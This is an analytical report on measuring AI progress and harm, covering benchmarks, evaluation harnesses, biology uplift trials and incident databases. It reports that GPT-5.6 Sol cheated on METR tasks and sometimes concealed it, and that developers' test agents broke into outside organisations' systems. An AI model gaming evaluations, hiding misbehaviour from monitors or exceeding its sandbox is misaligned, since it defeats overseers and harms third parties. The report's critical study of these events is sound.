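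Even measures of adoption depend on how much use a company decides to count. When the engineer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, Google replied that 40,000 of its engineers used agents every week. Yegge proposed a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both could be right, because a few people account for most use. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens.

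They suggest instead measuring the share of engineers who use agents on most working days. An engineer can't raise that figure by leaving one agent running all night, and a new model that uses more tokens for the same task doesn't affect it. Token totals remain useful for budgeting, since the people who used the most over five weeks will probably need the most in the next five.

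## Test scores as measures of ability and danger

Most of the evidence on whether compute measures capability comes from test scores. Mertens and colleagues compared training compute with scores on a multiple-choice test, and the ECI, which analysts compare with spending, is also built from test scores. Errors in the scores therefore carry over into conclusions about compute and spending.

Random errors in scores make the relation between compute and scores look weaker, but leave its slope about right on average. Errors that grow over time are worse. If newer models were trained on more of a test's questions than older ones, a regression would attribute the points gained this way to compute, because newer models also tend to use more training compute.

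### How METR estimates a time horizon

Ho and colleagues checked their capability scores against METR's time horizons, which use a unit that people understand. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that these horizons measure the time a person needs for a task, not the time the model runs.

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. The tasks range from a few seconds of work to many hours. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores the attempts. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

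p = σ(β × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for the ECI. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the bracket by the same amount as going from eight to sixteen.

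A model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 would have these chances of success:

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The same model would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so nobody should rely on it for an hour's work.

A strong model's estimated time horizon depends mainly on the longest tasks, because completing nearly all the short ones shows only that its horizon is longer than they are. If the model also completes most of the long tasks, the fitted success curve crosses 50% beyond the longest task, and the horizon is an extrapolation. METR said in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

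### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

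METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model and its attempts are the same. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 24 equals about a year and a half of progress.

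All three treatments can mislead. Counting cheating as failure penalises Sol on tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. If Sol cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, discarding those attempts also removes many likely failures and makes the estimated horizon too long.

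The confidence intervals show how much information METR lost. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was less than five times the lower. With the cheating attempts discarded, the upper end for Sol is almost 900 times the lower and equals more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on how well METR detects cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but an interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to support that ranking.

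METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. The trend is weak evidence here because it can't show whether a particular model departs from it.

Cheating is also evidence about danger, which a measure of ability leaves out. METR noted that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, but was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents. METR might become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. As with recorded incidents, a fall in METR's count of cheating attempts could mean either less cheating or less detection.

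### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A model can also gain an unfair advantage before the test begins. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024, became a standard way to report progress. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model has to change the project's code, and automated tests that it can't see check the change.

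The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were at fault for the remaining failures. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

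OpenAI chose problems that a good model kept failing, and a faulty test is one reason to fail, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16% of all 500. If the other 418 were all sound and nobody could pass the 82 honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only slightly above the best model's 80.9%.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the problems in training, which is likely because the projects and their fixes are public. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Another sign was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model used the project's release notes to identify a detail that the hidden tests required.

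Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record had gained in six months, so a leak of that size could account for the whole gain. This doesn't prove that it did, and OpenAI did not estimate how much leaked answers had raised any model's overall score.

Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so a score of 80% could come from a strong model whose correct solutions were rejected or a weaker one that remembered the answers. Leaked answers probably matter more as a benchmark ages, because once models have solved most of the sound problems, further gains increasingly have to come from the faulty ones, where remembering the original fix helps most. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Statistical comparison with other benchmarks can raise suspicion about a benchmark, but engineers had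 to read the individual problems in SWE-bench Verified to find out what was wrong with it.

### How software changes a score

A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports results with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can continue from earlier work.

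| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 percentage points. Reducing the effort from maximum to none lowered the score by 27.5 points with the Standard harness but by only 2 with the Provider Adapter. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the run that scored 62.7%, which cost about $26,000.

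Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's score was about 8 times Sol's on that harness, compared with about 13 times in the mismatched comparison. Sol could also do better with different software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes enabling the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

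ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A regulator concerned about misuse needs the higher of the two scores, because a determined user will choose the better software. Even identical conditions may favour a model that is good at writing notes.

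Harness changes also make it harder to validate training compute as a measure of capability. If a developer improves the harness between two releases, scores rise without any additional training. An analyst who compares each model's best published score with its training compute would attribute the improvement to the wrong cause.

The games also differ from most real work. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

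### Written tests of dangerous knowledge

Test scores are even harder to interpret as measures of danger. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators often give it written questions about laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a February post for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run a laboratory trial of AI assistance.

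These tests now barely separate the leading models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which a developer published in November, includes a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. The median expert scores below 31% on it, and the five best models scored within one percentage point of each other. These results support the claim that several models know more than most experts, but they don't show which model is most dangerous.

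Danger depends on what people can do with a model that they couldn't do without it, a difference known as uplift. A model's score on a written test is a surrogate endpoint for uplift, so investigators have to check whether giving people the model changes the outcome. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

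### The laboratory trial

Answering questions at a computer is still different from doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models, including o3, with their safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that modelled work needed to produce a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

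In the trial, 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with language models either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned their trial for success rates of 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even if twice as many people had finished with language models as without them (10 versus 5), the difference would not have been statistically significant at the 5% level.

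The other results suggest some benefit from language models. On one basic task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and they got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in one analysis and estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. This estimate applies to a single task, not the whole sequence. They chose the analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

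That whole interval lies just below the computer study's interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies measured different things, so comparing their intervals isn't a formal test of the difference. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high score on written questions translates directly into practical help.

### Why written scores overstated the help

Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests measured what models could tell an expert. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert who uses a model can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which a novice often can't do. The participants' experience fits this explanation. Over the eight weeks, people with language models came to find them less helpful, while people without them increasingly thought the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because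 a demonstration conveys manual skills better than text does.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. They received four hours of training, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image for advice. But heavier users were not clearly more successful at the one task where the researchers could check this.

Bad advice was another part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task that began with planning on a computer. Only 29 of the 60 participants had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original coding had counted 56 participants as getting a crucial choice right, which put the success rate at 21% and seemed to point to a lack of manual skill. Many of those 56 had requested several options and later used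 the wrong one.

The people with workable plans may also have been more skilled with their hands, so correct advice would not necessarily have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%. The finding still weakens the argument that novices will always lack the practical skill, however good the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and answer poorly written questions better.

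### Limits of the trial

The trial gives no estimate for today's models, because most of the models it used dated from the first half of 2025 and two newer ones became available only in its last weeks. It also doesn't show whether models help people with laboratory training, who could judge the answers better and may be more likely to succeed at something dangerous.

Other features of the design make it hard to predict what would happen outside the trial. Nobody had to carry out a complete project. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which made success easier, but participants could work only during the sessions and could not ask anyone for help, which made it harder.

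No repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a later trial of similar size, in which 157 people worked on cybersecurity problems between September 2025 and January 2026. Attackers can do that work entirely on a computer, so the results would not settle how much newer models help in a laboratory.

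Forecasting a trial's results is a poor substitute for repeating the trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting, to predict the trial's outcome. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence with the internet alone and 27% with language models. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with language models to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

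Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of such a trial would change their estimates of actual risk. If 25% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them, the median forecaster would raise the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecast risk would only about double, even though people with a model were five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. A laboratory trial is therefore also a proxy for danger, though a closer one than a written test.

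### Acting on test scores as a precaution

Developers can't wait for a trial of every model. The researcher writing for METR explains that a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A benchmark takes effort to build, but developers can run it on each new model.

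Written tests used to be most useful for ruling out danger. A model that knew less than an expert about laboratory problems probably couldn't give a novice expert-level help. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, so their scores no longer rule out danger, but high scores don't establish it either. Only a study of people using the models can show how much the models help them.

A high score can still justify precautions without proof that a model makes an attack likely, because a missed danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters put the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.2%. Suppose, for illustration, that such an outbreak would do $1 trillion in damage and that safeguards removed a tenth of the risk. They would then prevent $200 million in expected damage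 that year. Safeguards also have drawbacks, such as refusing legitimate questions from scientists.

Companies also have reason to act early because filters for dangerous questions probably take months to develop, and a company that waited for a trial to reveal a problem would have nothing ready. METR's contributor recommends developing safeguards before trials show a need for them, and running trials perhaps twice a year to check the cheaper tests. Between trials, a company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if new evidence is worrying. It can't do that once it has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, so a high score warrants more caution before such a release.

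## Public counts of AI incidents

Incident databases list harm that has already happened, unlike written tests and laboratory trials, which measure danger beforehand. The databases don't measure harm directly, because they contain only the events that somebody noticed, reported and got accepted. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies on software.

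### How the two databases work

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. He modeled it on aviation, where investigators record each accident so that other companies can avoid repeating it. Anyone can submit a news article or another public document through a web form. Editors, some of them volunteers, then decide together whether the document describes an incident, according to an AI Incident Database post. They combine all reports of the same event into one numbered entry.

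The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which counts even if the cars hit nobody. Because harm only has to be alleged, contributors need just a plausible argument that it occurred, and editors don't have to prove it.

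The OECD's monitor starts with a commercial news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. For events that mention AI, the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a small language model that discards those that look irrelevant and a larger one that sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones in the monitor and determines whether to merge them. An expert group helped write the definitions, but no step requires a person to approve an entry.

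The OECD defines an incident as an event that involves actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly have led to harm. A self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anyone is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the AI Incident Database counts it as an incident. The AI Incident Database has a separate category of "issues" for harms that have yet to occur or be detected, and its editors plan to align this category with the OECD's hazards. Such changes can move events into or out of a yearly count.

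### The yearly counts

Yearly figures usually come from the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the April 2026 edition, gives the latest total. The 2023 figure in the table is calculated from the growth rate in *Responsible AI* (2025).

| Year | Incidents in the AI Incident Database | Edition of the AI Index |
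|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 149 | 2025 |
| 2024 | 233 | 2025 and 2026 |
| 2025 | 362 | 2026 |

The yearly number had stayed under 100 until 2022. Recorded incidents then grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

These totals are provisional because editors keep adding events from past years. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series from a copy dated 20 April 2026, warns that its figures may not match the database's latest totals. An older copy, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), has the same warning.

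The revisions make growth harder to calculate. The 2026 edition repeats the figure of 233 for 2024 from the 2025 edition. If nobody has updated it, the comparison with 362 is fair in one respect, since editors had about the same time to find each year's events. If editors had since found another 40 events from 2024, the revised total of 273 would give growth of only 33%, which would be too low because editors would have had an extra year to find the 2024 events.

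The dip in the 2022 count could reflect limited intake of reports by the database, fewer events or less press coverage. No primary source appears to confirm that intake was limited. The closest is a December 2022 post, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), which describes a backlog in the review queue. The backlog consisted of items that did not meet the criteria for an incident, so it is not evidence that editors left genuine incidents unprocessed.

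The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, a monthly peak, and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that average rate, it would list about 3,900 a year, nearly 11 times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Stanford HAI attributes the difference to the monitor's automated search in many languages, but still prefers the smaller database for its stable records. The OECD's daily intake is also unclear, because its description of the method gives both about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day.

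### From an event to an entry

An event enters the AI Incident Database only if a journalist covers it, somebody submits the coverage and an editor accepts it. The chance that an incident is recorded, the last factor in the formula for recorded incidents, is therefore itself a product:

chance of being recorded = chance of press coverage × chance of submission × chance of acceptance

Suppose that 1,000 harmful events happen in a year, the press covers 10% of them, people submit 20% of those to an incident database, and its editors accept 60% of the submissions. The database gains 12 entries. If each percentage rises by about a quarter, to 12.6%, 25.2% and 75.6%, it gains 24. The count doubles even though the number of harmful events is the same and no single stage has changed much.

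Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told *TIME* that the rise in incidents is partly due to greater media scrutiny of AI (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Journalists also favor surprising or controversial stories, so a new type of failure may get wide coverage at first but none once it is familiar.

One possible correction is to divide incidents by all news about AI. On the monitor's website, the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news even though they seem to get more media attention. The falling share makes it harder to treat the rising totals as proof that AI has become more dangerous per use. It doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the volume of AI news doesn't measure exposure. For example, if investment news triples while use and harm both double, the share can fall even though harm per use is unchanged.

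The language of the sources also has a large effect on the counts. The database relies almost entirely on English-language reports, though an editor can change that by searching elsewhere. An AI Incident Database (2026) roundup lists 109 new entries from February to April 2026. Many were older events that earlier searches had missed, and the editor had focused on news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and Southeastern Europe. A plot of entries by country would show a rise in that region, which could come entirely from the editor's choice of where to search.

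A small number of people submit many of the reports. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database on 10 March 2025. A handful of submitters had contributed hundreds of reports each, and most others just one. The most active were current or former editors. Seven incidents involved police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that this focus may reflect the interests of a few editors who submitted many such reports.

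The number of reports per incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, does not measure public attention either, although the database's founders had hoped it would. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones no longer added anything, or when they ran out of time.

Richards and colleagues conclude that the incidents in the database are an incomplete and unrepresentative set of AI harms, and that such data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often harms occur. They found that 39% of the incidents harmed members of the public and 35% harmed users of the system, but they don't generalise these figures to AI harm outside the database.

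Editors' time limits the last stage. An AI Incident Database post on automatic classification gives the growing volume of reports as the main reason to use language models. So far, that work is about sorting incidents into categories. If models also began to decide which reports to accept, the database could take in far more of them, which would raise the count even if incidents were no more frequent.

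### A change of method at the OECD

In November 2024, the OECD's monitor replaced its earlier system with language models. The OECD's *Event Registry data* explains that the old system used a smaller model trained to judge whether a sentence described an AI incident. It read English articles, used a wide definition that included potential harm and deviations from expected performance, and counted simple statistical credit scoring as AI. The new system uses the OECD's 2024 definitions and covers other languages. Until the OECD finishes reclassifying older events with the new method, part of any change in the counts across November 2024 may come from the switch.

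The old system was also probably less accurate in use than in its published tests. In testing, 89% of the sentences it labelled as incidents described one (its precision), and it found 90% of the sentences that did (its recall). The test set contained 245 sentences that described incidents and 94 that did not. These figures imply that the system found about 220 of the 245 and raised false alarms on about 27 of the 94, or 29%.

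Incidents are far rarer in the news than in that test. If only 50 of every 1,000 sentences described an incident, and the system mislabelled the rest at the same rate as in the test, it would find 45 incidents and raise about 275 false alarms, a precision of 14%. The real figure was probably higher, because the developers had chosen test sentences that resembled incidents, and ordinary news is easier to reject. But precision depends on how common incidents are, so readers could not calculate the monitor's error rate in daily use from the published 89%. The OECD's description of the new method gives no comparable test results.

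The monitor can also count one event more than once. It collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be counted as a separate event. A harmful episode that leads to a lawsuit, an inquiry and a trial could therefore be counted as several incidents over a year.

### What counts as one incident

Inconsistent merging has causes besides software. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents, and two schemes that researchers had used to classify some of them, looking for cases that were hard to handle under the database's editing rules. All five authors have worked on the database or its classification schemes. They found four common ambiguities.

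The timing of harm is often unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole scandal. An editor could also have justified one per family, which would have made the yearly total much larger.

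The same failure can also happen many times. A popular chatbot with a small error rate may mislead thousands of people in much the same way. The database's editors have proposed calling such repetitions "variants" of a known incident, but the press often decides how to group them. By March 2025 the database had 41 entries on crashes involving systems that Tesla had both developed and deployed, and a single entry for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

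In January 2026, *TIME* described a more extreme case, in which people were using xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. By one estimate, the system produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A database editor could count the episode as one incident, or count each victim or each image separately. Counting it as one incident keeps the database manageable, but gives the episode the same weight in a yearly count as a chatbot's offensive joke.

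The database accepts cases in which harm is spread across a society without an obvious individual victim. One entry concerns a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues consider such cases among the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

In many cases, the facts are missing. Press reports rarely explain which model was involved or how it worked, and if a customer modified the system or destroyed the logs, even the developer may not know. Saying that AI caused a harm also requires a judgment about what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe. The researchers advise recording how certain each fact is, as one of the classification schemes already does.

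Clearer rules reduce disagreement about labels but do not eliminate it. The developers of another scheme, which classifies harms, repeatedly revised their definitions and examples, and people applying it still disagreed about some incidents. A label's meaning can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. In 2023 the database's editors began to tag official responses from the companies that had built or used the AI system. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the definition. Many instead recorded reactions from victims, parents or politicians, so counting the tags would not show how often companies respond.

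### Intrusions by developers' own AI agents

In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents were serious and unusually well documented, but they are still difficult to count.

The most obvious difficulty is deciding what counts as one incident. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part. Most people would call this one attack, but counting each agent's participation as an incident would give almost twice as many incidents as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July covered intrusions into three organisations. A database that counts disclosures would record one incident for each company. Counting victims would give three for Anthropic and one for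 OpenAI, while counting agents would probably give OpenAI many more than Anthropic.

All of these units are valid. The number of victims is the most useful for estimating damage, and the number of agents may be more useful for studying how a failure spreads among copies of a model. But comparisons can mislead if the unit changes from one year to the next, or if editors have grouped two companies' incidents differently.

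Trends in incident counts also depend on whether incidents are dated by occurrence or by disclosure. Anthropic's July disclosure covered events going back to April, and in September Google confirmed one from May. A chart by date of occurrence, drawn in early July, would have shown none of them, while the same chart drawn in October would show incidents in the spring. A chart by date of disclosure would show a cluster from July to September, and anyone who used it to judge whether the newest models were getting worse would attribute some of the spring's events to the summer's models.

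Dating incidents by occurrence is better for linking them to a particular model or safeguard, but counts for the latest months will always be too low until late disclosures arrive. Counts by date of disclosure don't need revising, and they show when outsiders could have reacted. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and METR published its findings on 26 August, so the OECD monitor, which uses a four-day window, could well treat the August coverage as a new incident.

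Search effort also changed during those months. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's. Once one developer has found that agents in a test reached real systems, other developers have a strong reason to check their own old records, and reporters have a reason to ask them about it. The dates alone don't show how much of the later disclosure came from such searches. If a company finds an event from April because it started looking in July, the additional entry is evidence about its earlier monitoring and doesn't mean that agents became more dangerous in July.

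A fall in the count would be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations from 23 July 2026, which left fewer occasions for an intrusion. Suppose a company normally runs 1,000 such tests a month, and two of them on average lead to an intrusion. If it cuts testing to 250 a month and the models stay the same, it should expect one intrusion every two months, and the chance of a month with none rises from 14% to 61%. A month without intrusions during the halt would therefore be weak evidence that the models had become safer.

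The halt may still have prevented harm, and an analyst who wants to know how many organisations suffered intrusions should count the lower number as a real improvement. It is not, however, evidence about the models, because judging those requires the number of tests as well as the number of intrusions. The UK's AI Security Institute can report the number of tests for the runs it conducts itself, but press-based databases don't collect it.

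### Kinds of harm and rates of harm

The best defence of incident databases is that they show which kinds of harm exist, even if they can't show how often each one occurs. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used the AI Incident Database in this way. From a study of more than 200 incidents, the report distinguishes six ways in which AI leads to harm:

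- developers design a system to do harm;
- users misuse a system that its developers meant for something else;
- attackers interfere with a system;
- a system makes errors or treats people unfairly;
- people fail to supervise a system properly;
- a system works as intended but does harm in the setting where someone has deployed it.

Hoffmann then checked the list against 200 randomly chosen incidents, because the first set was not random and the database had grown by more than half since the work began. A regulator can use such a list without knowing the rates. For example, security measures may prevent attacks and misuse, but they don't address a system that works as intended but is used in the wrong setting.

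The same data can't support the report's conclusion that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, which would be an argument against regulating AI by training compute. Many of the incidents involve simple systems built for a single purpose, which proves that weak models can do damage. But estimating the correlation requires incident rates. Simple systems have been in use for longer and in more places, so they could account for many incidents while being safer per use. Hoffmann acknowledges that the database overrepresents events that attract attention, and that each entry may cover several harms.

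Large changes in the mix of reported incidents are better evidence of a real change than small ones. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, up sharply since 2022. Booth reports that deepfake video has been involved in more incidents since 2023 than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Changes in reporting alone are unlikely to explain a shift this large, especially since the tools became much better and easier to obtain over the same period. The fall in reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination in 2025 was smaller, and may have happened only because journalists found these subjects less newsworthy.

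The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) treats its findings as trends in media coverage. It sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and describes whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent.

The absence of a kind of harm from a database is much weaker evidence than its presence. Hoffmann points out that some harms, such as the effects of relying too much on AI at school or of AI companions on human relationships, rarely occur as separate events. These could be among the largest harms and still not be counted.

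### From press reports to mandatory reports

Laws that require companies to report incidents could fill some of the gaps in public counts, but they would also make counts from before and after the laws took effect hard to compare. In the European Union, the date when mandatory reporting starts depends on the kind of system. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

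The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or built into medical devices. The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty is in a different chapter and may formally apply already, but it will probably produce few reports until the main requirements take effect.

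Suppose that 1,000 serious incidents happen each year and a press-based database records 50 of them. A new law then covers 40% of the incidents, and companies report three quarters of those, so the authorities receive 300 reports. If the database switched to official reports, its count would rise from 50 to 300 with no additional harm. If it used both sources, the increase would depend on how many incidents appeared in both, and editors would have to match the two lists to avoid counting incidents twice.

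The count might also not rise at all, because the reports go to authorities, who may not publish them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the infrastructure for collecting, analysing and distributing such data at scale does not yet exist. The European and Californian reporting duties also cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, so they probably exclude most events now in the AI Incident Database.

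Switching to mandatory reports would change the mix of incidents as well as the total. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, often because a scammer had used a deepfake tool that nobody could identify. No company will report those, while a large developer with a legal department would report failures that no journalist had heard about. The data would therefore contain fewer scams and more failures at known companies, even if the harms stayed the same.

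Companies may also respond to the law by recording less. McGregor explains that a detailed account of what went wrong is useful to engineers, but also to people who want to sue the company. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. If courts extend this kind of liability to AI, companies could become slower to classify an event as a harm, and the number of reports could fall for legal reasons. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. This might make products safer but leave outsiders with fewer reports to count.

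McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because officials already have experience with them and the politics are easier. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting. If governments follow this advice, intrusions by AI agents would enter official statistics well before discrimination or harmful advice. The totals would then make security look like a larger part of AI harm than it is, unless the authorities clearly label the data as security incidents, which McGregor also asks them to do.

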